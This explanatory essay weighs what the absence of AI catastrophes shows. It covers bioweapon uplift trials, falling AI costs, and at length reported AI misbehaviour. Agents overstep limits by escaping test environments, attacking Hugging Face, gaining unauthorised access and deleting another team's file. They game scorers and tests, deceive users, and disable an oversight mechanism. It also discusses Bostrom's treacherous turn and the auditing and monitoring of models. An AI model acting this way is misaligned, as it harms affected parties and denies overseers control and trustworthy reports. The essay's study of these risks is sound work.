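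### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate committee there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would supply the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks, allowing many more people to carry them out. The three years have passed without such an attack. But Amodei was predicting a capability, and the absence of attacks is a poor test of that prediction because very few people have ever attempted such an attack.

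Trials with novices are a better test. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the non-profit Active Site and their colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on biology tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus but were not dangerous. Half the participants could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group.

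Those percentages represent four people and five people. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial this small would probably have missed the effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 AI models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

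AI helped much more on written and computer-based tasks. In another trial published in early 2026, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The difference between the trials fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that the main barrier is skill people learn by practice. But both trials used models that are well over a year old, and more capable models may be better at talking someone through a failed experiment.

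Safeguards may also partly explain the absence of observed attacks. Anthropic began applying stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help novices make such weapons. The public would probably not know if those protections had stopped anyone.

### Does falling cost make past silence expire?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best general case for scepticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that new technology changes the world slowly because people and institutions take years to adopt it, which gives society time to adapt its defences. They think the most important defences against misuse lie outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can still catch the fraud. They also expect AI to help defenders, as earlier tools for finding software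 flaws did.

Much of the record supports the view that the threat from AI misuse has been overstated. Deepfakes added little to the fakes that campaigns could already make, and criminals ignored adversarial examples because they had easier methods. Early evidence from Mosk's study also suggests that AI has so far helped companies disclose many more flaws without attackers exploiting more of them. But Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as it is at exploiting them.

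The main reply is that many attacks have not happened because they cost too much, and the cost is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

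Suppose an attack needs $100 of AI per target and earns $1 on average. If the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, the attack breaks even in less than two years. The hacker who reportedly broke into more than 100 websites for $50 paid less than 50 cents per site, so the cost of AI is already negligible for some attacks.

Suppose that the attack rate rises in proportion as the price falls, so that it grows 13-fold a year. All the years without an attack so far, however many there have been, then amount to less than five months of exposure at today's rate, and the coming year contains 12 times as much exposure as the whole of the past. By the rule of three, observing no attacks so far puts an upper bound of three on the number we should have expected up to now, but a bound of 36 on the number to expect in the next year.

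The attack rate will rarely grow that fast. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given ability falls 75-fold a year at first but only about fivefold a year two years later, and they warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to real-world costs. One reader commented that real work also requires retries and checking, which are probably not getting cheaper as quickly.

Attackers also have other expenses. If an attack costs $5 in AI and $5 in payments to the people who move the stolen money, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total only from $10 to $5.38, and no further fall can take it below $5. This supports the sceptics on elections, where making the fake was never the expensive part, but it supports the other side on break-ins, where the main expense was skilled labour. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that cheaper,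 mid-tier models can now do much more of that work, so a criminal no longer needs the most advanced model, or an account with the company that monitors it.

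## What does it show if AI systems have not been caught causing a catastrophe of their own?

In the cases so far, people used AI to do harm or attacked AI systems. "Misalignment" is a different danger, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Some researchers fear that a misaligned system will one day escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of a system that has done so, but by late 2026 people had observed a good deal of smaller misbehaviour.

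### Observed misbehaviour

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, sometimes cheat. The security company Gray Swan publishes the results of its own safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

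These figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Measured rates may also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute treats the rates from its own tests as lower bounds because the AI model it uses to look for cheating may miss some cases. An agent that cheats in only 0.8% of runs still has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs.

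Users also report misbehaviour. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports from public posts. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm and 3.4% severe harm, though nobody has verified the reports.

The most serious incidents occurred during tests and training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of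 loss-of-control incidents*, write that OpenAI agents under evaluation also attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software to it.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and METR thinks the abilities it has observed fall well short of what an agent would need to survive a determined effort to shut it down.

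### The sceptics' argument

The case that the threat is overstated has four premises:

1. Researchers predicted that AI systems would do serious harm by pursuing aims of their own.
2. Capable AI systems are now in wide use, so the harm has had a chance to occur.
3. It has not occurred, and everyone would know if it had.
4. The laboratory experiments that seem to show the danger do not show as much as people think.

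The argument is weakest on exposure, because the most alarming forecasts are about systems more capable than today's. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts human extinction if anyone uses anything like current methods to build AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities. Years without such a system do not test that forecast. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub (2025), thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" and is still very worried about future ones, and these views are consistent.

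The third premise holds for catastrophes but not for lesser harms. AI agents have now broken into other companies' computers, which is part of what the worried researchers predicted. A sceptic can still say that the damage was small.

The best support for the fourth premise is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Excitement about such results faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. Trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. His longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange,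 which suggested that he was signing almost at random until he got what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the scheming research, which they say has too many anecdotes, too few control conditions and no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also separate capability, what a system is able to do, from propensity, what it tends to do. In one experiment they review, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism that stood in its way. This shows capability but is weak evidence of propensity, because a model that was merely following instructions might have done the same, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

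The paper treats the risk as serious and calls for better methods for that reason. It appeared a year before the incidents of 2026, which nobody had staged to demonstrate scheming.

Those incidents are still hard to interpret. The agents were taking hacking tests, so their task was to break into something. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back, according to a critic quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow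 task.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Misconfiguration cannot explain this case, because the access was deliberate. Together these incidents are good evidence that agents will do harmful things to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that any system has a long-term aim of its own.

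### Failed prophecies

Sceptics also point to a longer history of false alarms about new things. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), Scott Alexander answers one version of this argument, which says that people were wrong to think coffee would ruin society, so people who fear AI are wrong too. Alexander replies that people have also feared things that did happen, so a list of mistaken fears is evidence about AI only if there is some reason to think the fear of AI belongs on it.

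*Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024) considers a danger that begins at some unknown point. A cautious person will start warning before that point, so the early warnings are bound to be wrong, and people will have stopped listening by the time the danger is close.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that no generation of AI will be dangerous, and a 5% chance for each of the next ten generations that it will be the first dangerous one. Someone warns about every generation, and the first seven turn out to be safe. The chance that any of the ten is dangerous has fallen from 50% to 23%, so the false alarms are evidence for the sceptics. But the chance that the eighth is the first dangerous one has risen from 5% to 7.7%, because the probability assigned to the first seven is now spread over the remaining possibilities.

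This defends only people who said that each generation *might* be dangerous. If someone had given each one a 50% chance of being dangerous, the probability of seven safe generations in a row would have been under 1%, and it would be reasonable to stop trusting that person's forecasts.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave another reason to distrust a good record. He described an AI system that understands its own situation and has aims that conflict with those of its developers. While it is weak, they can switch it off or retrain it if it misbehaves, so cooperating serves its aims best. As it becomes more capable, it cooperates more convincingly. Once nobody can stop it, it has no reason to cooperate and acts on its real aims. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". If he is right, a long period of good behaviour in a closed environment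 is a poor reason to release a system, because a dangerous one would behave well too.

Bostrom adds that the turn need not involve deceit. A system that aims to make its owner happy may do so by being useful while that is its best method. If it later becomes able to put electrodes in the owner's brain, the same aim leads to very different behaviour. The system was not pretending earlier, but its record comes from conditions that no longer hold.

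Good behaviour by a weak AI system can't refute the prediction that it will turn against people once it is stronger, since a well-aligned system and a patient misaligned one would both behave well while weak. For the same reason, good behaviour is no evidence that a turn is coming, and treating it as a bad sign repeats Earl Warren's mistake about sabotage. The case for expecting a turn has to rest on other grounds, such as arguments about what aims training produces.

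Bad behaviour, oddly, is evidence against a patient system. Suppose an agent often cheats and gets caught:

| Hypothesis about the agent | Probability before | Chance of being caught cheating often | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well aligned | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| Misaligned and careless | 30% | 80% | 87% |
| Misaligned and patient | 10% | 5% | 2% |

The chance that the agent is misaligned in some way rises from 40% to 89%, but the chance that it is biding its time falls from 10% to 2%, because an agent protecting its reputation would be unlikely to cheat in most of its runs.

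That reassurance applies to the agent that cheated but may not apply to its successor. Developers train their models not to repeat the misbehavior they catch, which may remove the fault or only its visible signs. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly argues that companies' alignment scores may be good only because training taught the models to game the tests. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

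The claim becomes easier to test if its supporters say what we should see before a treacherous turn. Concealment takes skill, so systems should be bad at it before they are good. If developers watched closely through several generations of systems and never saw a clumsy attempt to hide an aim, that would count against the treacherous turn. They have seen clumsy deception, as METR's list shows, but lying about a task is not the same as hiding a long-term plan.

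Researchers can also measure how good they are at finding hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a group at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to have a hidden aim, and three of the four teams asked to find it succeeded. If an audit has a 75% chance of finding a hidden aim and finds none, someone who thought there was a 20% chance of one should lower that estimate to about 6%. But a more capable system might hide its aims better than the model in the experiment, and then the 75% would be too high.

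Many developers also read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to lie in their chain of thought.

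The most direct refutation of the theory would be a system that could overpower its developers but kept behaving well. Supporters of the theory should say in advance how capable such a system would have to be. Nobody can safely run that test, though, because if the theory is right, the result would be a catastrophe.

### What 10,000 clean tests can establish

Suppose a company tests a model 10,000 times and sees no serious failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model 100 million times a day, the upper bound is 30,000 serious failures a day. The company would need 300 million clean tests to bring that bound down to one a day.

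Widespread use soon provides more evidence than testing can. A single day without a reported serious failure lowers the upper bound on such failures from 30,000 a day to three if users would notice and report every one, or to 300 if they would report only 1%. Behaviour in real use also deserves more weight because models can sometimes detect tests.

How much these figures matter depends on the kind of misalignment one fears. A flaw that shows up in most conversations would appear within the first few tests, but one that shows up once in a million uses has a 99% chance of staying hidden through all 10,000 tests, and then appears about 100 times a day once the system is in use.

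Researchers disagree about which kind is more dangerous. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90% confident that current systems do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, but still thinks misalignment would carry more than a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe even if nobody ever built a worse kind of system. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the danger comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals, though he was not confident. Clean tests are weak evidence about the main danger if RohanS is right, and stronger evidence if Cotton-Barratt is right, unless the systems he describes are also good at hiding their goals.

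### METR's review of Anthropic's case

AI companies have begun to explain why they think their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how the company trained the current models, and direct assessments of them.

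The part about earlier models is an argument from silence, and the report warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Having several kinds of evidence helps, but perhaps less than it seems. If each of the four is 30% as likely to look reassuring when a model is misaligned as when it is not, and they are independent, together they reduce a 50% probability of misalignment to 0.8%. But if there is a 20% chance that a misaligned model would be good enough at concealment to make all four look reassuring, the probability falls only to 17%. Much of the other evidence therefore depends on the claim about covert capabilities.

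Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

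The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions.

METR has itself treated a lack of reports as evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier claim that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found the company's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also includes "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the things it weighs. The inference about Opus 4.6 is sound because many people had access to the model and would have been eager to announce that it could do their research for them. A lack of reports about a model's hidden aims is much less informative, because users usually can't see those aims and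 the model may have a reason to conceal them.

Limited capability is a good reason for reassurance, but it may not last. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026), who is sceptical of an AI takeover, thinks unreliability protects people from one for now but expects that protection to end. It could end quite abruptly, because an agent that completes each step of a 50-step plan with 95% reliability completes the plan 8% of the time, while one with 99% reliability completes it 61% of the time. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the risk from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

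### Would smaller incidents come first?

If smaller failures would probably come before a catastrophe, people could wait for those failures before taking drastic action. Kapoor and Narayanan think this year's events support that view. The misbehaving agents became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

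Other evidence supports their side. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that the company had built to work on tasks for long periods. Before the model reached the public, limited use by OpenAI's own staff revealed new kinds of failure that its standard tests had missed, and the company suspended access.

The public got its warnings later than the companies did. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that OpenAI's agents began to break loose in May, but that outsiders learned of it only in late July and discovered in August that it was worse than the first announcements had implied. Anthropic found one of its four incidents in August, seven months after it happened. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts, but not the set that contained this incident. A delay of months matters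 more if models are improving quickly.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as bad. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a search with only a 47% chance of catching each one would still find all four about one time in 20. The search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it was not designed to find misbehaviour that left no such signs.

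METR's list contains no agent that successfully erased its traces, but investigators would have had trouble finding one. Not finding one is reassuring to the extent that we would expect agents of intermediate skill to have tried to erase their traces and failed. Under Bostrom's theory, though, the most dangerous systems are the least likely to give a warning.

People who expect warnings before a catastrophe should raise their estimate of the risk when the warnings arrive. Suppose that in 2025 you thought there was a 10% chance that AI was close to causing a catastrophe. You expected serious incidents within a year with 90% probability if it was close, and with 30% probability if it was not. A year without incidents should have lowered your 10% to about 2%, and a year with them should have raised it to 25%. It would be inconsistent to take comfort from the lack of incidents before 2026 and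 then dismiss the incidents that followed because none was a catastrophe, as NASA's managers dismissed O-ring damage before the Challenger disaster.

Companies did respond this time. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company's largest planned run would stay on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's new monitoring tools are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must stop the run.

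But people disagree about what the incidents were a warning of. Kapoor and Narayanan report that many cybersecurity practitioners blame companies for neglecting basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers blame the models' alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan see mainly a security problem, and would put additional money into controlling agents before alignment. If the safety researchers are right, better-sealed test environments will reduce the number of incidents without changing what the models tend to do, so a drop in incidents would be evidence of better containment but not of better alignment.
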